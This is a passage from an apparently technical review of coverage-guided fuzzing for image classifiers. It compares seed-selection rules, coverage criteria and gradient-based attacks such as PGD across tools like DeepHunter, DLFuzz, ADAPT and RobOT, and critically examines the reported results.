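The seed rule mattered more than the criterion. With NC as the criterion, switching from DeepTest's rule to the frequency-aware one tripled the number of errors, from 677 to 2,096. Switching from the worst criterion to the best under the frequency-aware rule nearly doubled it.

Favoring recent seeds works badly here, and TensorFuzz's formula suggests why. Suppose the 500 original images all enter the corpus at time 0 and new seeds then arrive one time unit apart. After ten arrivals, the 500 originals together have a 1.4% chance of being the source of the next mutant. After twenty, the chance is below one in a million. The fuzzer has in effect abandoned nearly all of its starting images and is working on the descendants of a handful. That may be a good way to search for a NaN, where each step widens the same gap between two logits, but it is a poor way to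 collect misclassified digits, because the originals that lie near a wrong answer are scattered through the whole set and most of them are never chosen.

The frequency-aware and uniform rules both avoid this, and they differ less than their formulas suggest, at least over 2,000 iterations. A uniform rule would pick each of the 500 original seeds four times on average if the corpus never grew, and only 1.6 times if it grew by one seed per iteration. Few seeds would be picked often enough to lose much priority unless $\gamma$ were very small. The 2,096 and 2,030 are therefore better evidence for spreading effort across many seeds than for DeepHunter's particular formula.

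Xie and colleagues also got a more awkward result for coverage guidance when they measured how fast KMNC rose under each seed rule, on LeNet-4 and on ResNet-20, a deeper network that classifies the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The frequency-aware and uniform rules did best. Random testing came next, ahead of both TensorFuzz's rule and DeepTest's, which the paper calls surprising. Those two configurations kept mutants because they raised KMNC, yet they reached less KMNC than a search that ignored it. Coverage feedback decides which mutants enter the corpus, but it can't help much if the fuzzer then chooses the wrong ones to mutate further.

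The configuration labelled "TensorFuzz" takes only its seed rule from TensorFuzz. It uses DeepHunter's mutations and a neuron-based criterion instead of the nearest-neighbour distance that Odena and Goodfellow designed to measure coverage, so this result does not show that TensorFuzz as a whole is worse than random search. With NC as the guide, both recency rules found more errors than random testing, 680 and 677 against 390.

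DeepHunter does not include a run that uses the frequency-aware rule without a coverage test. The tool's command line has separate options for coverage guidance and the seed rule, so most of what this run required was already in place. If the run had found close to 2,000 errors, spreading effort across seeds would explain most of DeepHunter's success. A result near 390 would have been good evidence that the success came from coverage guidance.

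*Time cost of seed selection*, a page of results on how the initial seeds affect DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and random testing, reports that coverage stops rising much once the set of starting images reaches a certain size, while a large set can still increase the number of unique errors. With NC as the guide, however, the error counts for DeepHunter and random testing tended to level off, and TensorFuzz's fluctuated or even fell as seeds were added. The significance tests use only five groups of data, so the details are uncertain. But if adding images can increase errors without increasing coverage, then coverage is an incomplete guide to how many errors a search will find.

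### Larger networks and quantization

LeNet-4 is tiny for an image classifier, but the 2018 experiments by Xie and colleagues covered seven networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which consists of full-size photographs. In their July 2019 paper, they report that DeepHunter outperformed TensorFuzz and DeepTest on coverage and on the number and diversity of defects found. Choosing seeds for diversity also generally worked better than choosing them for recency across these experiments, not only on LeNet-4.

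The same paper covers quantization, a form of compression that developers often use when they move a classifier from a server to a phone. DeepHunter was useful for finding defects in the compressed copy when it followed criteria that reward activations outside the training range, such as NBC and SNAC. If the compression is tuned to typical activations, the two copies would be most likely to disagree on unusual ones, which would explain the result. On ordinary misclassification in LeNet-4, however, NBC and SNAC both found fewer errors than NC. The best criterion may well depend on the kind of failure the tester wants to find.

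The claim that DeepHunter found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet comes from the abstract that Xie and colleagues gave for the conference programme. The abstract in the published proceedings omits the figure and says only that DeepHunter is useful for capturing such defects. It also softens "significantly outperforms" to "outperforms", so the earlier wording is not evidence of a statistical test. A fourfold gap on one network is a reason to try these criteria on quantized models, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be on another network.

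### A version in Huawei's library

DeepHunter was also the model for a fuzzer in MindArmour, Huawei's security library for its machine-learning framework, MindSpore (Huawei, 2019). The fuzzer uses DeepHunter's eight image transformations and adds three gradient-based attacks. Once a lineage contains an affine change or an attack, the fuzzer can add only pixel-value changes. MindSpore's documentation uses KMNC as the guiding criterion in its example and lists the other four criteria as alternatives.

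Huawei's copy differs from DeepHunter in ways that affect what it finds. It picks seeds at random and removes each one from the corpus after a single round of mutation, which produces 20 mutants by default. It keeps a failing mutant as a seed if coverage rose, which DeepHunter never does. The validity test uses the same thresholds of 2% and 20%, and a comment in the code describes the rule much as DeepHunter has it, but the code reverses the comparison. A mutant that changes more than 2% of the pixel values can change them by any amount, while one that changes fewer has to keep each change below 51. A brightness change across the whole picture therefore always passes, however extreme. The code also compares each mutant with its immediate parent instead of the original image, so the next generation can start from the brightened or darkened picture and is checked only against that.

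## DLFuzz and gradient ascent on neuron activations

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter change an input at random and then check whether coverage rose. DLFuzz, a fuzzer from 2018, instead changes the input along the gradient of chosen neurons' activations. It found several times as many failures as DeepXplore, the earlier tool it was designed to improve on. However, DLFuzz also follows the gradient of the network's class scores, which alone is a standard way to fool a classifier, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures it found result from coverage guidance.

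### DeepXplore with and without its coverage term

DeepXplore starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image that all of them put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and tries to lower that network's confidence in $c$ while keeping the others' high. It also tries to activate a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far. With $F_k(x)[c]$ for the confidence of network $k$ and $f_n(x)$ for the neuron's activation, it maximizes

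$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

DeepXplore calculates the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats until the networks disagree. It then saves the image, updates its coverage record and moves to the next seed. It never mutates a saved image further, so it uses coverage to direct the search but not to build up a corpus.

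Pei and colleagues tested the effect of the coverage term by setting $\lambda_2$ to 0 and to 1 in three experiments, each with 2,000 MNIST seeds. The term raised NC by just over one percentage point each time, but it reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

Pei and colleagues accept this loss because they want diverse failures rather than many copies of one. They report that the term increased diversity, from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first experiment, but they measure diversity as the total pixel change between each failing image and its seed. This does not measure how much the failures differ from each other. In this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a higher figure mostly means a stronger change in brightness. The networks may well have disagreed for the same reason at both levels of brightness change.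 The experiment therefore shows that DeepXplore found 10 to 14% fewer failures with the term, but it remains uncertain whether those failures were more diverse.

### How DLFuzz works

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, and a developer may not have a second one. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed this requirement by using the same kind of oracle as DeepHunter, which compares one network's answers before and after a change that should keep the label. The objective is

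$$J(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i(x)-c(x)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}n_j(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the network's confidence in the class it assigned to the seed, the $c_i(x)$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely classes, and the $n_j(x)$ are the activations of $m$ chosen neurons. By default, DLFuzz uses $k = 4$ and $m = 10$.

For each starting image, DLFuzz keeps a list of seeds that initially contains only that image. It picks a seed from the list, chooses the neurons, and by default takes up to three steps along the gradient. If a step changes the network's prediction, DLFuzz saves the mutated image as a failure and stops working on that seed. It adds a mutated image to the list if the image raises NC by enough and stays close to the starting image. The required rise in NC shrinks during the run because new coverage gets harder to find.

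Guo and colleagues offer four rules for choosing neurons:

1. Neurons that past tests activated often.
2. Neurons that past tests activated rarely.
3. Neurons with the largest weights, which may have more influence on other neurons.
4. Neurons whose activation is close to the threshold, which are the easiest to switch on or off.

The first two come from a belief in ordinary testing that code which runs very often or very rarely is likelier to contain defects.

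The default is the first rule, which is a strange choice for raising NC. A neuron that earlier tests have activated already counts as covered, so pushing it higher can only help indirectly, by activating others. One possible advantage is that such a neuron usually has a gradient to follow. A ReLU that outputs zero has a zero gradient, so the search may get no direction from a neuron that has never been active. All four rules raised NC by similar amounts, with the first slightly ahead. If the choice of neurons makes little difference, much of the extra coverage may come from the class-score terms, which also change the image.

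The distance limit is 0.02, on a scale Guo and colleagues take from earlier work on adversarial attacks. The published algorithm applies it to mutants that become seeds but not to failures. The failures on MNIST had average distances of about 0.27 to 0.28. If these figures are on the same scale as the limit, a retained seed had covered at most about 7% of the distance to a typical failure, so retained seeds can't have helped the search much on MNIST. On ImageNet the average was between 0.01 and 0.017, so they could have helped more.

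The algorithm could also inflate the failure count. It decides whether to keep a mutant before it checks the label, so a misclassified mutant can become a seed. DLFuzz then tries to move that seed away from the wrong class. Read literally, the pseudocode would record a later mutant that returned to the correct class as another failure.

### The comparison with DeepXplore

Guo and colleagues tested three small digit classifiers on MNIST (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) and three large ones on ImageNet (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50). They used 20 starting images for each network.

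| DLFuzz relative to DeepXplore | Average | Range over the six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs found | 338.59% more | 135% to 584.62% more |
| Size of perturbation | 89.82% smaller | 79.56% to 96.77% smaller |
| NC | 2.86% higher | 1.10% to 5.59% higher |
| Time per adversarial input | 20.11% less | 67% less to 59.42% more |

The first figure depends heavily on when each tool stops. DeepXplore moves to the next image as soon as it finds a disagreement, so 20 images can yield at most 20 failures in one pass, and it found all 20 on MNIST. DLFuzz can return to an image through its seed list, and its lowest MNIST count was 47, or 2.35 per image. DLFuzz's whole advantage on MNIST may therefore be additional failures from images that DeepXplore had already got a network to misclassify.

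It is also unclear whether the two tools had the same amount of time. Guo and colleagues say in one place that both tools had the same time limit, and in another that both had the same number of inputs. The times per failure fit the second description better. On MNIST, DeepXplore found 20 failures at 0.71 seconds each, which is about 14 seconds in total. DLFuzz found at least 47 at 0.56 seconds or more each, which is at least 26 seconds.

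DLFuzz's perturbations are smaller than DeepXplore's partly because the two tools change images in different ways. DeepXplore only shifts brightness or adds dark rectangles, imitating poor lighting or dirt on a lens, so its changes are visible by design. DLFuzz can alter each pixel separately, so it can generally fool a network with less total change. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 of DLFuzz's failing images and found none whose content had changed.

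DLFuzz was faster than DeepXplore on average, but the difference varied widely between networks. It took about a third as long per failure on the two VGG networks, but 16.7 seconds against DeepXplore's 10.5 on ResNet50. Guo and colleagues attribute the delay to choosing among ResNet50's 94,056 neurons. Targeting activations requires this selection, which could take longer on larger networks.

The experiment compared DLFuzz only with DeepXplore, which is also guided by class scores and activations. It did not test random search or a version of DLFuzz without the coverage term. The abstract of the journal version, *Coverage Guided Differential Adversarial Testing of Deep Learning Systems* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2020), repeats the main figures and again mentions only DeepXplore as a comparison.

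### Which term produces the failure

With $\lambda=0$, DLFuzz's objective lowers the score of the current class and raises the scores of the closest competing classes, which is already an adversarial attack and requires no coverage measure. A tester has to know what would have happened without the activation term before attributing a failure to coverage.

The three-neuron network from the first section shows how the two effects can get mixed up. Give it two classes, A with a score of $h_1$ and B with a constant score of 0.15, and count a neuron as active if it exceeds 0.15. The seed (0.9, 0.7) gives $h_1=0.2$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=0.1$, so the network answers A and NC is 1/3. If the fuzzer chooses $h_3$ as its target, the objective is

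$$J=0.15-h_1+\lambda h_3$$

Near the seed, $h_1=x_1-x_2$ and $h_3=x_1+x_2-1.5$. The class-score part therefore has the gradient (−1, 1) and $h_3$ has the gradient (1, 1). Multiplying the gradient by a step size of 0.05 and adding it to the seed gives these results:

| Terms followed | Gradient | New input | $h_1$ | $h_3$ | Answer | NC so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores only | (−1, 1) | (0.85, 0.75) | 0.1 | 0.1 | B | 1/3 |
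| Both, with $\lambda=1$ | (0, 2) | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.2 | B | 2/3 |
| Activation only | (1, 1) | (0.95, 0.75) | 0.2 | 0.2 | A | 2/3 |

The class scores caused the new failure, and the activation term caused the rise in coverage. A tester who ran only the version with both terms would see the two together and might conclude that one led to the other. The DLFuzz experiment is similar to having only the middle row, without the other two for comparison.

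The terms' effects are easy to separate in this example because their gradients are at right angles. If the fuzzer chose $h_1$ instead, with $\lambda=1$, the gradients would cancel and the input wouldn't move. If it chose $h_2$, whose activation is zero, the activation term would add nothing to the gradient. In a real network, the activation term could also help, for instance by moving an image out of a region where the class scores are nearly flat.

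*DLFuzz* appeared in November 2018. Within months, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the "adversary-oriented search", though it calls its evidence preliminary. An experiment by Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, is consistent with this. They ran the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. With 2,000 altered images for each of three datasets, it produced 509 errors and DeepXplore produced 72. But the two methods allow different kinds of change, and Zhang and colleagues say that neuron coverage guided the tests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a coverage term. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a cleaner design in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*,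 adding a coverage term to a standard attack and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Learning which neurons to target

In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) present ADAPT, a tool whose objective is the summed activations of ten neurons in the hidden layers, with no class scores. ADAPT keeps mutants that add coverage and stay close to the original image.

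While it runs, ADAPT learns which neurons to target. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron is in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are in the top tenth and whether any test has activated it. A strategy gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. A neuron's score is the sum of the weights for the features it has, and the ten neurons with the highest scores become the targets.

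ADAPT begins with 100 random strategies and tries each one from the original image. It then selects 50 strategies from up to 300 of the most recent trials, favouring those that together covered the most and those that covered the most individually. To make a new strategy, it picks two of these, takes each weight from one or the other at random, and adds a little noise. After making 100 new strategies, it starts another round.

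Lee and colleagues compared this with choosing neurons at random and with the rules from DeepXplore and DLFuzz. Every method had ten minutes for each of 20 MNIST images and an hour for each of ten ImageNet images, and ADAPT's learning counted towards its time. The table gives the number of different wrong labels found when NC was the coverage measure. Each pair of starting image and wrong class counts once, however many mutants produce it.

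| Network | ADAPT | Random neurons | DeepXplore's rule | DLFuzz, often-active neurons | DLFuzz, three rules in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 73 | 38 | 26 | 3 | 33 |
| LeNet-5 | 109 | 39 | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| VGG-19 | 265 | 56 | 25 | 9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

ADAPT also beat random choice on all four networks with TKNC as the measure, most clearly on VGG-19, where it found 300 wrong labels and random choice found 10. The fixed rules did much worse. Random choice found more wrong labels than DLFuzz's default rule in all eight combinations of network and measure, and in four of them it also beat using the three rules in turn. So Guo and colleagues' heuristics were not reliably better than picking neurons at random, at least without the class-score terms.

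The default rule's results also show that a raw count of adversarial inputs can be misleading. On LeNet-4 with TKNC, the rule produced about 21,600, more than ADAPT's 19,100. But all of the default rule's inputs came from a single image and had the same wrong label, whereas ADAPT's had 48 wrong labels across 16 images. Lee and colleagues explain that the most active neurons stay the same throughout a run, so the fuzzer keeps pushing the image in much the same direction.

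The study's random baseline chooses its target neurons at random, but it still follows their gradients and keeps mutants that raise coverage, so it isn't random search. The comparison therefore tests how to choose neurons, not whether keeping mutants for their coverage helps. TensorFuzz was the only method in the study that didn't use gradients, and it found no adversarial inputs in any setting, despite working about 1.7 times as fast as ADAPT. The mutants had to stay very close to the originals, and random noise that small rarely changes a network's prediction, with or without coverage guidance.

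ADAPT is still better evidence than DLFuzz that coverage is a useful guide. It rewards strategies for coverage alone, and its learned strategies found more kinds of mistake than choosing neurons at random did in the same time. On VGG-19 with NC, the methods ranked in the same order by coverage as by wrong labels.

The search does use some information about failures, though. One of the 29 features records whether a neuron was active when an earlier mutant fooled the network, and on both LeNet networks it was among the three features that ADAPT learned to favour most. On three of the four networks, ADAPT also favoured neurons in the last quarter of the layers. These neurons are close to the class scores, so raising one's activation may have much the same effect as raising a rival class's score. On VGG-19 neither feature was among the top three, yet ADAPT's lead over random choice was largest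 there, so these two features probably don't explain all of its success.

*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) still calls ADAPT a state-of-the-art coverage-based technique. But Lee and colleagues did not run ADAPT without the coverage test for keeping mutants, or with strategies rewarded for something other than coverage. The fuzzing loop that Zhang and Sui use as their baseline would make such experiments easier, because a tester could change either the direction of its mutations or its rule for keeping seeds without changing the other.

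## The case for following the model's loss instead of its coverage

If a failure is a wrong answer, the most direct guide to it is the classifier's loss, which measures how close the current answer is to being wrong. A search that raises the loss therefore moves toward a mistake. Researchers who hold this view consider coverage guidance indirect, because it rewards unusual activity inside the network, such as a newly active neuron, whether or not the answer changes too.

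Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give a reason why the analogy with ordinary programs might fail. (They are not the team that built GRIST.) A program's behaviour is mostly discrete, so running a new statement means using new functionality, whereas a network's behaviour is continuous, and a neuron that rises slightly above its threshold may mean nothing in particular. Continuity also gives the tester feedback that the "bad!" program didn't provide, because almost every change to the input shifts the network's class scores a little, and the tester can see whether they shifted the right way.

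### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to raise the loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularized in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write $J$ for the loss, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\varepsilon$ for the most that any pixel may change. From an image $x$, each step computes

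$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t}J(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The attack usually begins from a random point within the limit. Its one-step relative is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Zhang and colleagues used in the CAGFuzz comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

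Each step of the attack takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. When the tester needs the gradient only with respect to the pixels, the backward pass does about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A ten-step attack, with a final forward pass to check the result, therefore takes about as much computation as 21 forward passes, which would let a random fuzzer test about 20 mutants.

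A linear example shows why the gradient can help that much. Suppose the gap between the top two class scores depends on the 784 pixels of a digit, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction given by the gradient narrows the gap by 78.4. Moving each by 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the gap by only 2.8, and half of the time the gap widens. The gradient step is therefore 28 times as large in effect, the square root of 784, and the best of twenty random tries would still fall far short of it. Unequal weights would shrink the advantage, and real networks are not linear. But the same effect probably explains why TensorFuzz found nothing in Lee and colleagues' study of ADAPT, which allowed only tiny changes. The argument is much weaker for large changes such as rotations.

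Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, which random search doesn't need. Coverage guidance has a much smaller advantage in this respect, because a fuzzer also needs access to the inside of the network to record neuron activations. A tester without access could also run the attack on a similar network and try the resulting images on the target. Madry and colleagues expected such transfer attacks to be weaker, and they found their best models considerably more resistant to attacks without direct access. Coverage does have one advantage over gradients in quantized networks, where rounding makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere but leaves the activations as easy to read as before.

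### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing from the DLFuzz experiments, an attack with and without a coverage term. They took PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and gave each an extra term that raises NC. With $\delta$ for the change to the image and $h$ for the network, the extended CW attack solves

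$$\min_\delta\ \alpha L(h(x+\delta),y)+\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty+\lambda\sum_l \mathrm{div}(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),U)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the network gets closer to a mistake. The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the activations in each layer $l$ with a uniform distribution $U$. It penalizes layers where activation is concentrated in a few neurons, which pushes less active neurons towards the threshold. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

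The attacks targeted four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two driving networks, producing 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. The suites' average success rate fell steadily as the weight on the coverage term increased.

| Weight of the coverage term, $\lambda$ | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
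| 100,000 | 35% |

DeepXplore's ablation gave a result in the same direction. But almost any second objective would draw an attack away from its first, so the decline doesn't show that coverage is an especially bad objective. A control with an arbitrary term of equal weight would have shown whether it is. The table does show that this coverage term didn't help on average, even at the lowest weight tried.

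Harel-Canada and colleagues also correlated NC with attack success for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. In seven of the eight pairings of attack and threshold, the average correlation across networks was between −0.08 and 0.10, so there was no consistent relationship. On ResNet56, the correlation was moderately positive for both attacks at the two middle thresholds, from 0.52 to 0.59. These figures do not support the conclusion in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects.

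The evidence on naturalness is somewhat firmer. For the CIFAR-10 and driving images, the study used two scores developed to judge image generators. One, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much a set of images differs from the originals, so lower is better. It tended to rise with NC, and none of its 32 correlations showed the strong improvement that the hypothesis predicted. With PGD, however, more than half of the naturalness results were not statistically significant, perhaps because PGD's fixed limit leaves little room for the images to differ in quality.

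The third test concerned how evenly a suite's predictions spread over the classes. If a share $p_k$ of the predictions falls in class $k$ out of $|C|$ classes, evenness is

$$-\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log|C|}$$

which is 1 when every class is equally common and 0 when the network always gives the same answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues report that raising NC skews the predictions. The correlations don't bear this out as a general rule, since their averages across networks are all slightly positive.

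A smaller experiment shows how skew can arise, though. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than most other digits do, so the easiest way to raise NC is to make other digits look like an 8 to the network. After Harel-Canada and colleagues raised the NC of 300 evenly divided digits by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as 8s. Raising coverage did produce failures, but many of them were the same mistake. The evenness score they give for this suite, 0.26, can't be right, because a 45% share for one class implies at least 0.30, even if all the other predictions fall in a single class.

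The attacks have no corpus and use coverage only through the gradient, so they don't test how a fuzzer decides which mutants to keep. The result is therefore more direct evidence against designs like DLFuzz than against DeepHunter.

### DeepHunter against PGD

Yan and colleagues compared whole tools. For each of eight networks, they generated 1,000 images with DeepHunter and 1,000 with PGD, then counted how many from each set the network got wrong. The last three networks in the table classify photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

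| Network | Dataset | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| SADL-1 | SVHN | 61.7% | 100% |
| SADL-2 | SVHN | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| SADL-3 | SVHN | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on every network except VGG-16. The comparison gave both methods the same number of images but not the same amount of computation, and PGD needs many more passes through the network to produce an image than a single mutation does. The comparison also had no random-search baseline, so it can't show how much coverage guidance contributed to DeepHunter's results.

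DeepHunter's percentages are hard to interpret. In a later experiment from the same study, LeNet-1 correctly classified about 88% of the coverage-guided images before any retraining, a failure rate of about 12% rather than 92.5%. Yan and colleagues must have generated or selected the two sets of images differently. The table is good evidence that PGD nearly always succeeds, but not of how often a DeepHunter mutant fails.

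PGD also changed the images less. On SVHN, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.031 for PGD and about 0.7 for DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that PGD's images are of better quality, but concede that the measure is not ideal because it penalizes harmless rotations.

Yan and colleagues also altered the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time on all the networks. Failures therefore don't require new coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* suggests this is because adversarial examples are spread throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If nearly every region contains failures, reaching a new one has no particular advantage. New coverage could still help find other kinds of failure, or seeds that lead to them, which this experiment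 did not examine.

### What the replication confirmed

Two years later, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a larger network, ResNet-56, and satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, which have four times the resolution of the other images. They also added FGSM, a gradient method that needs less computation.

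Yang and colleagues confirmed the main result, that gradient methods uncover more failures than DeepHunter. They also confirmed that retraining on sets with ever higher coverage does not steadily improve a network. They then retrained networks on two kinds of failing image, those that had raised coverage and those that had not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first kind should produce better networks. None of the differences on 11 measures of quality was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Several measures share exactly the same p-value, which typically happens with small samples, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The result neither supports nor refutes the idea that coverage picks out better tests.

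Yan and colleagues found that retraining a network on the failures found by one method did not fix those found by the other. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images still scored about 0% against PGD in nearly every case. Networks trained against PGD scored 45 to 51% on SVHN under that attack, but became about 5 points worse on the coverage-guided images. One of the original explanations, which did not hold up, was that the methods change images differently, since PGD adjusts pixel values while DeepHunter can also rotate and blur.

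To check this, Yang and colleagues built a version of DeepHunter that could only adjust contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise, all of which they class as differentiable. Training with gradient methods still did not repair the failures it found, so rotations and other changes that PGD can't make don't fully explain the gap. PGD's tight limit on the size of changes may matter more, because a network trained to withstand faint, carefully aimed changes has not been trained on images that are much too dark.

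This supports a common objection to gradient methods, that they mostly find failures very close to the original image. PGD finds those failures very reliably, but a tester who ran only PGD would miss failures that ordinary changes in lighting or angle can cause. However, the objection is a better argument for DeepHunter's mutations than for its coverage guidance, because random search can use the same mutations, and so in principle can a search that follows the loss. For instance, the loss usually varies smoothly as an image is rotated, and with only one angle to choose, a tester could try a few dozen and keep the one with the highest loss.

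### RobOT and the value of a failure

Fuzzing can aim to improve a network as well as to find more failures. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) judge a test by how much the network improves after training on it, and use the loss to find tests that help. In 2024, *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* still called RobOT the state of the art in robustness-oriented testing.

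The raw loss is a poor way to compare tests from different seeds, because some images are much easier to push to a high loss than others. Wang and colleagues instead ask how much further the loss could rise near a given seed $x_0$. For a test case $x'$, the first-order loss (FOL) is the largest increase that the gradient predicts for any move within the limit:

$$c(x')=\max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x-x',\nabla J(x')\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert\nabla J(x')\rVert_1-\langle x'-x_0,\nabla J(x')\rangle$$

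A value of zero means that no small move would raise the loss, so the search has converged. For Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues shorten the measure to $c(x')=\varepsilon\lVert\nabla J(x')\rVert_2$, dropping the second term because their proof mistakenly measures distance from $x'$ instead of $x_0$. If the loss peaks at the edge of the permitted region, the correct value is zero but theirs is positive. Their version in effect measures how steep the loss is, so it is also close to zero when the network is confidently right, and a low value alone doesn't identify a strong test.

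RobOT's fuzzer follows nearly the same objective as DLFuzz, with FOL in place of the neuron activations:

$$\sum_{i=2}^{k}P(c_i)-P(c_1)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{FOL}(x')$$

$P(c_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely class. The fuzzer keeps a mutant as a seed if its FOL is the highest so far or falls below a tiny threshold, and saves it as a test if the label has changed. It keeps both extremes because a mix of strong and weak adversarial images may be better for training than strong ones alone.

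Wang and colleagues gave this fuzzer and ADAPT the same running time, then retrained the network on what each had found. They measured the gain in accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half from FGSM and half from PGD. CIFAR-10 used ResNet-20 and the other datasets LeNet-5. These are the results after 20 minutes:

| Dataset | Failures, RobOT | Failures, ADAPT | Gain, RobOT | Gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
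| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT, the tool guided by coverage, found more failures on every dataset, including after 5 and 10 minutes, and about a third more overall. This is evidence against the simple claim that following the loss finds more failures in the same time. But ADAPT also follows gradients, so the result doesn't show that coverage guidance beats random search. Wang and colleagues observe that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around one seed, but unlike Lee and colleagues, they don't count distinct mistakes.

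RobOT's tests were more useful for retraining, by a wide margin on Fashion-MNIST and a modest one on SVHN. However, the evaluation favours RobOT because it measures robustness to FGSM and PGD, which both raise the loss by changing pixels, much as RobOT does. Yan and colleagues had already found that retraining helps mainly against the kind of change used to make the training images.

Wang and colleagues found the same limit in the reverse experiment, where they retrained networks on images from the two attacks and tested them on images from coverage-guided tools. Accuracy was on average 19 points lower on DeepXplore's images than on the attacks' own, 23 points lower on ADAPT's and 26 points lower on DLFuzz's. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks classified only 14 to 19% of the tools' images correctly. A fairer comparison would have scored RobOT and ADAPT on failures that neither tool had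 influenced.

The study included DLFuzz only in the experiments on choosing tests for retraining, where its images improved robustness by 31% on average, compared with 48% for DeepXplore's and 53% for ADAPT's. The attacks often did better than all three on the simpler datasets. The study did not include DeepHunter. Wang and colleagues also did not run their fuzzer with $\lambda=0$, so how much FOL adds to the class scores is as uncertain as how much the activation term contributes in DLFuzz.

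### Guidance from explanations

Neither Yan's study nor Wang's has a random baseline. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) does, and its mutations are larger and more natural than PGD's. It represents a handwritten digit as a set of smooth curves and moves their control points, so a mutant looks like a digit in slightly different handwriting.

XMutant takes its guidance from explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the network's answer. For an image of a digit, the result is a heatmap. In one configuration, XMutant then proceeds as follows.

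1. Assign each pixel to the nearest control point.
2. Weight each point by the heat of its pixels, counting nearby ones more.
3. Pick a point at random, with heavier points more likely.
4. Move it towards the centre of the heat around it.
5. Run the network on the new digit and repeat until it gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out.

This shares the idea behind following the loss, that the search should change whatever the answer depends on, but it doesn't follow the loss directly. The random arm is an existing tool, DeepJanus, which picks the point and the direction at random. Chen and colleagues gave both arms the same step sizes.

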